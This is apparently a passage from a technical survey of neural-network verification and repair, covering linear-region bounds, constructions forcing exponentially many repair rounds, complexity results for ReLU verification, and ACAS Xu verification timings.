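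Smaller input sets contain fewer regions. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) bounds the number inside a ball around a given input. Its algorithm calculates how far each neuron's input can move within the ball. If only C neurons can switch on or off, the ball meets at most 2^C regions. For example, if 20 of 300 neurons can switch, the limit is about a million instead of 2³⁰⁰. Robustness requirements often concern such small neighbourhoods, so the local count matters more for them than the global one.

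Zhu and colleagues examined linear regions using MNIST images of the digits 0 and 4, reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. During training, region boundaries tended to move away from the training images, but balls around those images still tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. Robustness requirements may therefore apply where the regions are relatively dense.

### Few rounds despite a million vertices

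The number of vertices is only an upper bound on the number of rounds. In one example, a network has output c − T_L(x) on [0, 1], and this output must be at least zero. Repair may change only the output bias c, so the linear regions do not change. The bias starts at 0, and J = |c|.

An optimal verifier returns one of the peaks, where T_L is 1 and the output is −1. Removing this counterexample raises c to 1, which makes the output nonnegative everywhere. One counterexample is enough for any number of layers, although the general bound for L = 20 is 1,048,578 verifications.

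A small change to this network makes the choice of verifier critical. Let the output be

c − T_L(x) − x.

One extra neuron in each layer after the first can carry x forward to the output. The peaks of T_L are at the odd multiples of 1/2^L, and at a peak x, the output is nonnegative only if c is at least 1 + x. The last peak therefore requires the largest c. An optimal verifier returns that peak first, so the loop again needs only one counterexample.

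Now suppose that an early-exit verifier always returns the leftmost violated vertex. It returns the first peak, and removal raises c just enough to satisfy the requirement there. The valleys between the peaks now satisfy it too, but the second peak is still slightly too high. The verifier returns that peak next, then the third, and so on through all 2^(L−1) peaks. For L = 20, that is 524,288 counterexamples. A loop with frozen regions is therefore guaranteed to terminate if the verifier returns vertices, but it may take a long time.

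### A case that needs every vertex

A repair loop with frozen regions and an optimal verifier can take exponentially many rounds, even for a linear model, if the objective has many minima. The termination studies discussed so far do not include an example of this.

Take a model with two inputs between −1 and 1 and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which must be at least zero. Let the objective be

J = |b − 1| + | |w₁| − 1 | + | |w₂| − 1 |.

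This objective reaches its minimum of zero at four sets of parameters, each with a bias of 1 and weights of 1 or −1, one for each choice of signs. Each set violates the requirement at exactly one corner of the input square, where the output is −1. At the other three corners, the output is at least 1. A counterexample therefore rules out only one of the four candidates, and counterexample removal then returns another.

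| Round | w₁ | w₂ | b | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |

The same construction works for n inputs if the preferred bias is n − 1. The objective then has 2ⁿ minima, and each violates the requirement at a different corner of the input box. The loop has to try all of them, so it needs exactly 2ⁿ + 1 verifications. This is the maximum of K + 1 that the theorem allows, and it is reached however the verifier and the removal step break ties.

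The number of rounds can also grow exponentially with depth in a network with a single input. Frozen hidden layers can turn the input x into n signals between −1 and 1. The first signal is 1 where x is above ½ and −1 where it is below, with a steep ramp in between. The second depends on T(x) in the same way, the third on T(T(x)), and so on. As x moves from 0 to 1, the signals pass through all 2ⁿ combinations of 1 and −1, changing one at a time. If the last layer applies the linear model to these signals instead of to n separate inputs, the loop again needs 2ⁿ counterexamples. For n = 20, the network has 21 hidden layers and fewer than 300 neurons, about as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, and the loop runs for more than a million rounds.

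The objective J causes the delay here. The valid parameters form a convex set, so the cutting-plane loop from the section on other termination arguments, which ignores J, would need at most about 80 candidates for n = 20. The example rules out a much smaller bound for every objective, even with frozen regions and an optimal verifier, but it does not show that an ordinary training loss would cause so many rounds.

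### The cost of each verification

The number of regions also affects how long each round takes. Even a loop with few rounds may be impractical if a single verification is too slow.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* describes verification of ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. This means that a "no" answer has a short proof, and that an algorithm that always verified networks quickly could also quickly solve every other problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. For verification, the short proof is the activation pattern of a counterexample, which a single linear program can check.

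The paper encodes a hard logic problem, 3-SAT, as a neural network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has n inputs, two hidden layers and 4n + 2m + 1 neurons besides the inputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Any other input gives an output no higher than it would if each input were rounded to 0 or 1. The output therefore stays below m − ½ for every input exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula, so a verifier that checks this bound also solves 3-SAT.

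Random noise can destroy a sawtooth's regions, but it does not make exact verification easy in general. The paper cites a result by Soltanalian on networks whose weights and biases all receive random noise. For such networks, no verifier that is always correct can run in polynomial time on average unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. (#P is the class of problems that consist of counting the solutions to an NP problem.) With two hidden layers, it is already NP-complete to decide whether the network computes anything other than a single affine function. A user therefore generally cannot expect to calculate K quickly before deciding whether to rely on the bound.

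### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Completeness results do not say exactly how long the hardest cases take. For that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes about

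2^(O(n·log log n / √log n))

steps, and this exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0.

Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported, including those that Stargalla and colleagues derive for deciding whether a network has more than a given number of regions. Fortnow points out that such bounds may still be true, but they would now need another proof. The NP-, co-NP- and #P-completeness results still hold because they never relied on the hypothesis.

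The refutation is unlikely to speed up verification soon. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 0.97n. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical SAT solvers. The algorithm also does not help with some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. ReLU verification probably has the same problem, since a translation would have to encode its linear arithmetic as well as the on-off choices.

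### Verification times in practice

Methods that compute every region become slow on large input sets. In the 2023 ACAS Xu experiments, exact analysis of the "clear of conflict" requirement averaged about 12.4 hours per network, and three networks reached the 48-hour limit. Another requirement averaged 98 seconds. A faster method that overestimates the possible outputs reduced the 12.4 hours to about 39 minutes, but it could verify only some of the networks. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) attributes its slow results on one ACAS Xu requirement to a large input range, which contains many linear regions.

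Verifiers that do not compute every region separately can be much faster. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the verifier nnenum checks all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. So the number of regions does not determine the running time, just as the number of vertices does not determine the number of rounds.

Some rounds of a repair loop can also take far more computation than others. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a verifier that starts in one linear region and moves outward, using linear programs to find neighbouring regions. On ACAS Xu, it found some violations in the first region and others within about 10,000 regions. Such a verifier can stop at the first violation it finds. But the final round has no counterexample, so the verifier must visit every region in the input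 set, even if the loop needed only one repair.
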